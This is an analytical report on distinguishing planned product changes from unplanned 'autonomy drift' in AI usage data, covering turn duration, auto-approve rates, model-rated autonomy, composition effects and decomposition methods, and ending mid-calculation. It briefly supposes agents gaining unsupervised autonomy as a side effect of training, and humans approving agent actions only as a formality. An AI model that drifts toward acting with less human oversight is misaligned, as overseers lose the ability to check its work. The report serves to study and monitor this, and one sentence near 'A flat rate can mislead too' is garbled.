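# Telling planned product changes from unplanned autonomy drift in AI usage data

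## What autonomy indicators measure and why they can rise

Companies that sell AI assistants publish statistics from usage records on how independently those assistants work. These include how long a system keeps going before it stops, how often a person approves or interrupts what it does, and how big a job people give it. Several of these numbers rose during 2025 and 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the longest stretches of unbroken work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had nearly doubled in three months. Anthropic may have changed the product to make it work longer without a person, or users may have given it bigger jobs and left it alone. It is also possible that nobody intended the rise, and that it resulted from a decision about something else or a new way of counting.

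The companies' own wording rarely settles why an autonomy indicator rose, because the same wording could fit quite different causes. Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of what people do with its Claude models, summarized one September 2025 finding as "Users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy", which attributes the change to users' decisions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) has a heading that reads "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", which doesn't mention anyone making a decision.

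Autonomy drift occurs when an AI system acts more autonomously in use without any developer having decided that it should. Detecting it in usage data requires knowing what the indicators measure.

### Assistants, agents and turns

A chat assistant answers a message and waits for the next one. An agent also takes actions, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Researchers have not agreed on a definition beyond that. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's are systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require some independence. For its study of usage, Anthropic used a broader definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Analysts can check whether a system fits this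 definition by looking at the logs, and because the definition doesn't require independence, they can measure the degree of independence separately.

The same language model can power both a chat assistant and an agent. The difference lies largely in the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to keep working. The surface is the product through which someone uses the model: a chat window, a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, or the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Surfaces separate chat from agency only roughly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns called at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. The study was written by OpenAI staff and academics, some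 of them under contract to the company.

A turn is the work a system does between a person's instruction and the point where it stops or someone interrupts it. For example, if a user asks for a bug fix and the agent reads three files, edits one, runs the tests, sees a failure, edits again and reports back, that is one turn. If the agent had asked after its first edit whether to go on, the same work would have made two shorter turns. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred.

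Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so for API customers it scores single actions and cannot follow a task from start to finish. Its turn-length series therefore covers only Claude Code.

### The indicators

An autonomy indicator is a number computed from usage records and interpreted as a sign of how independently an AI system works. Most published claims rely on six of these indicators.

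| Indicator | What it counts | Where companies have reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Clock time from the start of work to the stop, for one turn | Claude Code |
| Auto-approve rate | Share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each action | Claude Code |
| Interruptions | Share of turns that a person breaks off midway | Claude Code |
| Directive share | Share of conversations in which the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth | Claude chat and API |
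| Estimated task length | Time an experienced human would need for the task, as judged by a model | Codex |
| Model-rated autonomy | A score, assigned by a model, for how far the AI acts or decides on its own | API actions; chat and Claude Code conversations |

Turn duration looks like the most direct of these indicators, but Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. The rise that drew attention is at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Duration also depends on how fast the model produces output. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces it 2.5 times faster, so a turn can get shorter while the agent does the same work with as little supervision.

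For Codex, Johnston and colleagues report a similar-sounding measure, the total running time of a user's turns in a day. They count active time and pauses of up to 30 minutes, drop longer pauses, and add together turns that run in parallel. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile reach about 71 hours a day by this method. The total measures volume at least as much as independence. A person who runs ten agents for an hour each gets the same total as a person who leaves one agent alone for ten hours, though only the second has gone ten hours without giving an instruction.

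The auto-approve rate and the interruption rate can rise together, although the first suggests less oversight and the second suggests more. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible because a user who has already approved every step has little reason to interrupt. A rising auto-approve rate on its own therefore does not show that oversight has gone.

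A flat rate can mislead too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026)

One framework for describing how far a financial firm can rely on an agent covers cases where a human must approve the agent's actions but does so only as a formality. The agent then has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. To detect this, the framework uses evidence such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. None of the six indicators in the table records such evidence, so autonomy can rise without any of them changing.

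Estimated task length measures difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours. At the time, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a model may need far less time than a human for the same job. For Codex, OpenAI reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request in May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model made the estimates from a random sample of 0.1% of users, and OpenAI calls them directional. The share of users can rise because they send more requests, even if the typical request stays the same size, since each request is another chance to exceed eight hours.

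A large task need not be an autonomous one. *Intelligence Impact Quotient*, a proposed score for the effect of AI on an organisation, keeps the two apart, on the ground that a strategically important task can run in a tightly supervised chat. For each interaction, *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) computes

u = w₁ × (steps without user intervention) + w₂ × (hours of active running),

adds these up over a period into a total U, with less weight for repeats of the same workflow, and converts the total into a multiplier A = 1 + γ ln(1 + U). With γ set to 1, a doubling of U from 10 to 20 lifts A only from about 3.4 to 4.0. Whoever picks the weights and the logarithm also picks how steep a rise will look.

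The directive share and the model-rated scores depend on a model that reads and classifies transcripts. For the API, Claude scores each action from 1 to 10 by general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats the results as useful only for comparison. A single score can also hide which decisions the AI makes independently. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, a classifier credited people with about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only about 20% of those on how to do it.

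Anthropic has since added a scale for its own research work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Nearly all these series come from the companies that sell the products. The Next Web noted that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from a firm with a financial interest in the tool.

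### Why autonomy belongs to a deployment

These numbers reflect more than the model. Anthropic's February study describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and a footnote calls it a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design.

The best evidence that the product affects measured autonomy comes from a comparison of Anthropic's own products. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the AI's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5 and found that Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, its agent for general work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in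 chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions run on stronger models more often, so Anthropic also compared conversations on its Sonnet models alone, and a gap of 0.26 points remained. It concludes that the product likely matters more than the model. That may be right, but people choose which product to use. Some may open Claude Code because they already mean to hand over a whole job, in which case their intentions explain part of the product's apparent effect.

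Users of the same product differ considerably. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that a prompt from a novice at the task leads to about five actions and a prompt from an expert to about twelve. Each level of expertise is still associated with about 9% more actions after adjustment for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Johnston and colleagues found a similar spread in Codex. In the week they examined, 10.7% of OpenAI's staff never ran two turns at once, compared with 67.4% of users in other organisations. They argue that if capability alone drove use, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from, so the comparison reflects the users' setting as much as the users themselves.

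The model affects autonomy indicators by how often it chooses to stop. Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often Claude asks.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, rates autonomy by the user's role, from L1, where the user directs and decides, to L5, where the user only observes. It places chat-first assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5, and notes that autonomy can vary substantially within a single product. A model can therefore stay the same while the autonomy of the systems built on it rises.

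### Six reasons for a rise

When an indicator rises, six kinds of cause are candidates.

1. The measurement changed. A company may sample differently, redefine a category or replace the classifier. The June 2026 Economic Index, for example, came with a higher sampling rate and a new classifier for outputs.
2. The mix of users or tasks changed. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Index report of March, noted that signups from about February had brought in more casual users. Such a shift can move an average while every existing user carries on as before, which is a composition effect.
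3. The company launched something or altered a default. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. Reversing that default would raise the auto-approve rate at once, whatever users thought of it.
4. The model improved. It may now get through obstacles that used to stop it, or people may trust it with harder work.
5. Users or outside developers built loops and scaffolds of their own, so that the agent starts again without a fresh instruction or works through a queue.
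6. A decision taken for another purpose had a side effect. A developer that trains a model to pass more programming tests might end up with one that asks fewer questions.

These causes can act together or against each other, and Anthropic says it can measure only their net effect on turn duration. The suggested causes also depend on whether an indicator rises or falls. Automated use of Claude's chat product, which includes directive conversations, rose and then fell back in 2025. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) suggested better models and users' greater familiarity with them as possible reasons for the rise, and product changes as a possible reason for the fall.

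A change in measurement or mix can raise an indicator even when no agent acts more independently in any given use, so neither counts as autonomy drift. The other four causes can produce a real rise in autonomy, and for those it makes sense to ask who chose it.

### Who chose it

In this report, "the developer" is the company that makes the model or product under study. A developer-chosen change is a rise in an autonomy indicator that the developer intended, whether or not it was announced. A user-led change is a rise caused by what users or outside developers do with an unchanged product or model. A side effect is a rise caused by a decision the developer made for another purpose. Autonomy drift includes both user-led changes and side effects. If a bank builds a highly autonomous agent on Anthropic's API, the resulting rise is user-led from Anthropic's perspective, even if the bank planned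 every detail.

A rise in autonomy that comes from a better model can be the developer's choice, if the company trained the model to work longer alone, or a side effect, if the company wanted higher accuracy and longer unattended runs came with it. The usage data may look the same in both cases.

A company might switch a tenth of its users to fewer confirmation prompts without publishing a note about it. Outsiders would see autonomy indicators rise with no launch to explain it, so the rise would look like drift. It would still count as a developer-chosen change, because the classification depends on what the developer intended. The lack of a changelog entry is therefore weak evidence of drift, and outsiders often cannot get better evidence without the company's internal records.

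An effect that a developer foresees but does not want is harder to classify. Suppose engineers know that a change made for speed will also make the agent ask less often, dislike this, and ship it anyway. By the definition, the resulting rise in autonomy is a side effect, and therefore drift, because the change had a different purpose. One could argue that the engineers decided on the rise, since they knew about it and could have held the release back. This objection has some force because somebody weighed the rise and can account for it, unlike a rise that nobody foresaw. A record of drift should therefore state whether the developer foresaw it.

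Some features permit autonomy without setting how much of it people use. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists several, including Claude Code's /loop, /goal and /schedule commands and Codex's Goal mode and Automations. A company that ships a scheduling command surely means people to use it, but it does not fix how many will or how long they will leave the agent running. It is therefore sensible to split the rise in autonomy into two parts. The growth that the company intended the release to bring about is developer-chosen, while later growth, with the feature unchanged and no push from the company, is user-led. The auto-approve figures fit the user-led pattern, since the default stayed at manual approval while individual users moved away from it as they gained experience. Anthropic concedes that product design may explain part of the move, because users who start at manual approval can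 only move toward more autonomy.

There is slight experimental evidence that repeated use alone can lead people to delegate more, which is the kind of shift that would make up a user-led change. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science students, saw an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, they stated whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. The odds of choosing more delegation, adjusted for participants' trust in the system, rose by about 22% with each successive task. The result is exploratory and concerns stated intentions. Either learning or fatigue could have produced it, and the first 31 participants all saw the videos in the same order.

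The distinction matters because it affects what a developer can do about a rise. If the rise was planned, someone chose it, can explain why and can usually undo it, for instance by restoring the old default. If it is a side effect of training, removing it may take another round of training. If users caused it, the developer may have no remedy except to restrict a feature that many people use harmlessly. A company can also test a planned change before release, but its tests won't cover habits and loops that develop afterwards. Anthropic says that pre-deployment evaluations alone cannot fully characterise what a deployment does.

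Whether a rise in autonomy was planned doesn't determine whether it is safe. A company can deliberately ship a reckless default, and experienced users who manually approve fewer actions and interrupt more often may be supervising well. But somebody has to notice drift, and the people closest to it often have little information about usage. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user reached the rate limit.

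## When the measurement changes and not the behaviour

An autonomy indicator can rise severalfold because of how the company computes it, even if no agent does any piece of work with less supervision than before.

### Counting users with at least one large request

OpenAI's paper on Codex contains a very steep rise. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of active individual users sent at least one request worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's work in December 2025, and that 25.6% did so in May 2026. The obvious reading is that people now hand Codex much bigger jobs. But the statistic counts users, and one large request in a month is enough for a user to count. If each request has a chance p of exceeding eight hours, and a user sends n requests in the month, the chance that at least one of them exceeds eight hours is

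1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.5% in every month. A user who sends about 4 requests then has a 2.1% chance of being counted, and a user who sends 59 has a 25.6% chance. Growth from about 4 to 59 requests per user would reproduce the published figures even if the requests people gave Codex got no bigger.

This is only an illustration, because the paper does not report how many requests users send or what share of requests exceeds eight hours in each month, so readers cannot work out p or n. The paper also reports a one-hour threshold, which allows a rough test. If the number of requests grew but their size stayed the same, the same increase in number should explain both rows.

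| Users with at least one request worth more than | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in requests per user needed to produce the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2.8-fold |
| 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 13.9-fold |

A 13.9-fold increase in requests would have pushed the one-hour share to almost 100%, and a 2.8-fold increase would have lifted the eight-hour share to only about 6%. On this simple model, requests must have become larger as well as more numerous.

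The model assumes that all users are alike, but they aren't. If about three in ten users never send an hour-long request, however much they use Codex, the one-hour share can't go above 70%, and a fifteenfold increase in requests from everyone else fits both rows. An increase that large in five months would be remarkable. The paper's nearest measure of individual users' volume is total daily running time, which grew by about 50% at the 99th percentile during the period observed. That figure covers only the heaviest users, and it measures hours rather than requests. It still seems more likely than not that typical requests grew longer, but by much less than the twelvefold rise in the headline share suggests.

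The 0.1% sample comes only from individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data, so it excludes companies' accounts and everyone who opted out. Its data for February and March are partial. If the gaps removed some of each user's requests, they lowered the chance of catching a large one, and the curve would dip in those months even if behaviour had not changed. This does not affect the comparison of December with May, but an analyst could not safely use the months between to match the rise to a launch.

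### Clock time

Indicators that count minutes can also change when the same work takes more or less time. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish a job faster and that subagents (helper agents that work alongside the main one) let several parts proceed at once, while users may bring harder tasks that take longer. The user's computer also affects the time, because an agent that runs tests has to wait for them to finish.

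Suppose a model spends 20 minutes of a 40-minute turn producing output and the other 20 waiting for tests. A mode that produces output 2.5 times faster cuts the first part to 8 minutes and the turn to 28. If two subagents then run half the tests each, the turn takes 18 minutes. The agent has done the same work, with the same lack of supervision, in less than half the time. Slower servers or a less efficient way of running the tests would lengthen turns, also without changing autonomy. Autonomy can also change while turn duration stays flat. If output speed doubles and turns stay the same length, agents may be doing twice as much between instructions.

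The Codex measure of daily running time also depends on its 30-minute cut-off for pauses. A 31-minute software build adds nothing to a user's total, but shortening it to 29 minutes adds 29 minutes. Johnston and colleagues exclude turns run as part of a batch script, so a user who moves a job from a script to an interactive session appears to have given agents more time.

Among OpenAI's employees, the 99th percentile of this total rose by nearly 88% from April 7 to June 2026. Longer turns or more agents running at once could have caused the increase. The paper reports the number of simultaneous agents for only one week, so readers can't separate the two explanations. A count of actions or output tokens per turn wouldn't depend on speed, but some models write more tokens than others for the same job.

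### Ratings made by models

Usage logs record when a turn started and which tools an agent called, but not how hard the task was or whether a person was steering, so companies ask a language model to judge. In its study of API traffic, Anthropic gave Claude each action with its context, including the conversation so far and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Claude rated the action's risk and autonomy and the goal's complexity, and judged whether a human was involved. The researchers could not inspect the underlying records because of privacy constraints, so they validated the ratings against internal data where they could.

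In this validation, Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing anything, for example when an agent moderates messages that users have posted. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, including the 73% of actions that appeared to have a human in the loop.

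An overcount would do little harm to a trend if it stayed constant, but it need not. Write h for the true share of actions with a human involved and f for the share of the remaining actions that the classifier wrongly counts as involving one. The measured share is then

m = h + f(1 − h).

With h at 66% and f at 20%, m is about 73%. If a better classifier halves f to 10%, m falls to about 69%. This drop in measured human involvement looks like growing autonomy, even though the agents and their users haven't changed their behaviour. These rates are only examples, because Anthropic has not published a value for f. A shift in tasks could have a similar effect, since f is presumably higher for message moderation than for programming.

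A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, produces the Codex estimates of task length. Its instructions are to estimate the minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need without AI, excluding waiting time, builds and the AI's own running time. Johnston and colleagues tested it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. They conclude that the model can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones, and the correlations support that.

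The headline figure requires a more accurate classifier, because it depends on which side of the eight-hour line a request falls. Codeforces problems are self-contained coding puzzles, and the classifier's success on them is weak evidence that it can judge jobs that would fill a working day. Errors also accumulate, because the figure counts every user with at least one request above the line. If the classifier wrongly puts one request in 200 above eight hours, a user who sends 59 small requests has a 25.6% chance of being counted by mistake. The paper gives no error rate at that threshold.

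Some labels are easier to verify than others. Automatic logs can show that a session changed a file, but not that an agent had a lot of discretion. People have to check judgements like that, and they may disagree.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

The dependence on a model's judgement matters most for the figure that drew the most press attention in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, in which Anthropic's own models rate the company's AI research and development on the AL0 to AL5 scale. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, meaning it reaches AL4, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic built the measurement from internal work records, including Slack messages.

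The index increases when a piece of work moves from AL3, where AI does large portions under close human direction, to AL4, where a human mainly supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and none is at AL5, so roughly 65% is at AL3. If the rating model moved one in ten of those pieces of work up a level, the index would gain six or seven points even if nothing in the laboratory had changed. The written record may also change. Agents that post their own progress reports would leave more evidence of AI-led work than agents whose results an engineer passes on in conversation.

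Only a very large change in ratings or records could produce the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, so some of the rise is probably real. It is hard to tell from outside how much. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The company plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor metrics like this one.

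METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined a related quantity, how much AI speeds up the company's research. AP (2026) summarised the result as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. We would expect faster development if Claude were doing more of the work, but research can also speed up at AL3, so the result doesn't validate the 26%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

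A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Informed people can differ over a threshold even after seeing extensive private data, so a model that sorts work records into AL3 and AL4 may not draw the line where they would.

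### New samples and new pipelines

Even a perfect classifier gives a different average when it receives different records. Anthropic changed several parts of its pipeline at once for the June 2026 Economic Index report. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which lets analysts follow usage by the hour, and publishes monthly figures. It also added a classifier for what each conversation produces, and reports chat and Cowork together as "Claude conversations", separately from the API.

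Usage varies with the calendar, so the choice of dates affects the results. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A full week includes both, but the week itself may be unusual. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample that included the deadline would overstate such requests, and a monthly average would dilute them. Two reports can therefore show different tasks, and with them different levels of delegation, only because they cover different dates.

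Grouping the products differently can have a larger effect. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use on the API followed automated patterns, against about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat site. If a report that had covered only Claude.ai began drawing one record in five from the API, its automated share would rise from 50% to about 55%. Publishing API data separately prevents this. Some of the problem remains when chat is pooled with Cowork, because a series that once described chat now also covers an agent.

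Analysts can also change a result by weighting the same records differently. Johnston and colleagues report that the average engineer on an organisational account produces 26.8% of their output tokens on Codex rather than ChatGPT. Codex's share of all those engineers' tokens combined is 88.3%, because the people who use it most produce far more text. Both figures are correct, but a company that reported the first in one quarter and the second in the next would show agentic use more than tripling, even if engineers' behaviour had not changed.

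Anthropic's API study samples individual tool calls, so an agent that edits a file in ten small steps counts ten times as much as one that makes the same edit in a single step. To protect privacy, the study also leaves out groups of similar actions that come from too few customers or calls. As traffic grows, more groups pass that minimum, so highly autonomous uses that a few customers have been running for months could appear in the results for the first time and look new.

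### Separating the measurement from the usage

A rate per request would fix statistics of the "at least one" kind. OpenAI could publish the monthly share of Codex requests above eight hours, along with the monthly distribution of requests per user. The first turn of a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, so if people send more follow-up messages, the share of large requests falls even though the opening requests are as large as before. A separate rate for opening requests would therefore be useful too. Alternatively, OpenAI could sample the same number of requests from every user in every month. Anthropic did something close to this when it linked a survey to usage data in the June report, taking up to 20 sessions per person and dropping people with fewer than five.

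A change of classifier calls for a frozen sample, a fixed set of past conversations that the company scores with both the old classifier and the new one. What people did in those conversations can no longer change, so any difference in the scores comes from the classifier. Suppose the old classifier gave December's conversations an average autonomy of 2.6 out of 5, and the new one gives June's conversations 2.9. The company then runs the new classifier on December's conversations and gets 2.8. The apparent rise splits into two parts:

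2.9 − 2.6 = (2.9 − 2.8) + (2.8 − 2.6).

Changes in usage account for 0.1 points of the rise and the new classifier for 0.2. Running the old classifier on June's conversations gives a second way to split the rise, and the result may differ if the two classifiers agree on short chats but disagree on long agent sessions. Publishing both results would show how much the split depends on the method.

This method requires the company to retain the conversations, which raises privacy questions, and to keep the old rating model available. A sample frozen in 2025 also contains no examples of products that arrived later, so it needs regular additions. Re-scoring doesn't reveal errors that both classifiers share, such as mistaking a moderated message for human oversight. To find those, people must label a subset of conversations by hand, perhaps ones from employees or from users who agree to it.

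When a company changes its sampling, it can run the old and new pipelines over the same period and report the difference. The main text of the June report does not include this comparison. Continuous sampling makes it fairly easy, because Anthropic can treat any seven days of the new data as an old-style sample. Repeating this for many weeks would also show how much the earlier figures could have varied by chance. A third-party summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), lists automated use of Claude.ai at 41% in January 2025, 42% in March, 49% in August and 45% in November. If ordinary weeks differ by four points, that variation would be enough to explain the fall between August and November.

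## Changes in who uses the product and for what

Johnston and colleagues report that weekly active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, so a comparison between those dates mostly compares different people. Even if everyone who used Codex at the start of January was still using it in June, they made up less than a fifth of June's users. The newcomers also did different work, since growth was fastest outside software development. Average autonomy on Codex could therefore have changed substantially without any one person changing how they used it.

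A composition effect like this can appear even when a company counts and rates every session the same way throughout. Demographers and labour economists have a standard method for estimating its size.

### Splitting a rise into mix and behaviour

*Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two versions of the method. The version from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa sorts people into categories and compares two rates. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder used regression in theirs, which also handles continuous outcomes such as wages. Kitagawa's version is enough for an auto-approve rate with two groups of users.

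For each group, let s be its share of all sessions and r its auto-approve rate, with 0 marking the earlier period and 1 the later. The overall rate R is the sum of s × r over the groups, and its change is

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (s₀ + s₁)/2.

The first sum is the part due to changes in mix, and the second is the part due to changes within groups. The following example is invented.

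| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New users' share of sessions | 70% | 50% |
| Experienced users' share of sessions | 30% | 50% |
| Auto-approve rate, new users | 20% | 22% |
| Auto-approve rate, experienced users | 40% | 46% |
| Average auto-approve rate | 26% | 34% |

The average rises by 8 points. The shift in mix between groups contributes −0.2 × 21 + 0.2 × 43 = 4.4 points, and change within groups contributes 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 3.6 points. Reporting only that auto-approval rose by 8 points would therefore make the change within groups look more than twice as large as it was.

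Using the midpoint of the two periods is a convention. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, use one side as the benchmark instead, and ask for example what women would earn on average if employers paid them like men. The equivalent here is to apply the earlier rates to the later mix of users, which gives 30% and splits the rise into 4.0 points from mix and 4.0 from behaviour. Applying the later rates to the earlier mix gives 4.8 points from mix and 3.2 from behaviour. The results differ by 0.8 points because experienced users both grew in number and changed their habits more than new users did. Some analysts report the 0.8 points separately as an interaction, while the midpoint formula divides them equally between mix and behaviour.

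How the data is grouped usually matters more than which benchmark is used. Grouping users by experience, for example, won't reveal a shift from hobby projects to paid work. Anthropic attributed two thirds of the autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat to heavier delegation of the same tasks. It had grouped conversations by output, so its estimate of delegation could include any difference in users' expertise.

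### When a new user becomes an experienced one

The 4.4 points of mix may partly reflect changes in individual users, because people move from one group to the other as they gain experience.

Suppose a hundred people sign up in the same week and nobody joins or leaves afterwards. Each of them auto-approves 20% of their first fifty sessions and 40% of later ones. In one month 30% of all sessions come after a user's fiftieth, and in the next month 50% do, so the average auto-approval rate rises from 26% to 30%. The rate is still 20% among "new" users and 40% among "experienced" users, so the decomposition assigns all 4 points to mix, even though the whole rise came from people changing their habits.

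A product can produce the same figures even if no user changes their habits. For example, experienced users may always have auto-approved 40% of sessions and newer users 20%. If the newer users are losing interest, experienced users' share of sessions could grow from 30% to 50%. A company that looks only at group averages can't distinguish this from the first case. The difference matters because only a change in habits can be autonomy drift. The decomposition could count real drift as a change in composition and subtract it from the rise.

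The company can separate changes in people's behavior from changes in who uses the product, and how much, only by following the same people. It takes everyone who was active in both periods, calculates how much each person's auto-approve rate changed, and averages those changes. It should average over people, not sessions, because otherwise someone who has always auto-approved would raise the result just by doubling their usage. The rest of the rise comes from people who joined, left, or used the product more or less than before. The average covers only people who stayed, and those who stopped using the product between the periods might have changed differently.

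### Trust or selection in Claude Code

In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that auto-approval rose gradually, from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interpreted this as "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust", but users who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to leave the agent alone from the start.

The sample makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic's curve reflects differences between users rather than changes in individual users' behavior. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. Everyone in the sample contributes to the early part of the curve, including people who tried Claude Code for an afternoon, but only very heavy users contribute to the far end. The curve doesn't show those heavy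 users' first sessions separately.

Selection alone could explain the published averages. Suppose nobody's auto-approval rate ever changes, and future heavy users auto-approve 40% of the time from the beginning. If they run a share q of all sessions in the under-50 group, they contribute 40q percentage points to the group's 20% average. This is possible as long as q is no more than one half. If q is 5%, everyone else needs to average about 19%. Few people run five sessions a day, so q is probably far below one half.

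A gradual rise in average auto-approve use is weak evidence that individual users changed gradually. Auto-approve is a setting, and a user may change it once and leave it. If different users do so after 10, 80 or 300 sessions, the average climbs gradually even though each user switched all at once. Light users dropping out one at a time would also produce a gradual slope.

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) shows how misleading such a curve can be. It analysed over a billion Reddit comments and submissions from 2007 to 2014. Average posts per active user rose with time since a user's first post because less active people left, not because people became more active with experience. The study divided users by the year they joined and by how long they stayed. Those who stayed for years had posted a lot from the beginning, and their activity held steady or declined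 slightly.

Average comment length, by contrast, fell by about 14% between 2008 and 2014 but rose by about 16% among people who had joined in 2008. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and soon outnumbered the rest. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the overall trend is the opposite of the trend within groups. Barbosa and colleagues also found that people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner. Survivor bias, the distortion from observing only those who remain, therefore made the measured rise smaller, so analysts can't assume that it always exaggerates the effect of experience.

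Coding agents lose adopters as well. *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of agents that run inside software projects' automated workflows, reports that 10% of repositories drop them within a month and 44% within a year. These figures count projects rather than people, and some of the removals came in batches, as when 33 repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their Copilot setup together. Still, they can be used to estimate roughly how much departures could raise an auto-approval rate. If a user base that auto-approves 20% of sessions loses 44% of its members, and those who leave averaged 10%, the remaining users average about 28%. Even if those who left had never auto-approved, the average would reach only about 36%. Losses of that size could not double the rate alone, but requiring 750 sessions in five months excludes many more users than requiring them to stay for a year.

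The selection reading also requires developers to differ a good deal in how much freedom they give an agent, and they seem to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers on how much autonomy they grant in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. For instance, just over half gave agents high autonomy for testing, but 12% supervised even that closely. Experience may have produced some of these differences, since a survey taken at one time can't show how the developers began. About 70% of the variation reflected neither a developer's general level nor an activity's average, and may come from people treating particular activities in their own way or from noise in the ratings.

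Some individuals must have changed how they used the product, because manual approval was the default and anyone who used auto-approve had turned it on. They may have learned to trust the agent, or already wanted it to run alone and just found the setting. The published averages fit both explanations. The experiment by Chiatti and colleagues gives a little support to the first, because the same participants chose to delegate more as the tasks went on.

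The timing of the switch to auto-approve would help distinguish selection from a change of habits. People who arrive preferring an independent agent should turn on auto-approve within their first few sessions, while people who learn to trust the agent should do so after a longer run of good results. Anthropic can link Claude Code sessions, so it could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and plot their auto-approve rate over their first 50. A rate near 40% would favour selection, and one near 20% a change of habits.

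The rise in interruptions with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, allows a rough check of a different kind. Suppose a user's experience has no direct effect on interruptions, and all that matters is whether the session is on auto-approve. Let m be the interruption rate in manually approved sessions and a the rate in auto-approved ones. With auto-approve at 20% and then 40% of sessions, and the same number of turns in each,

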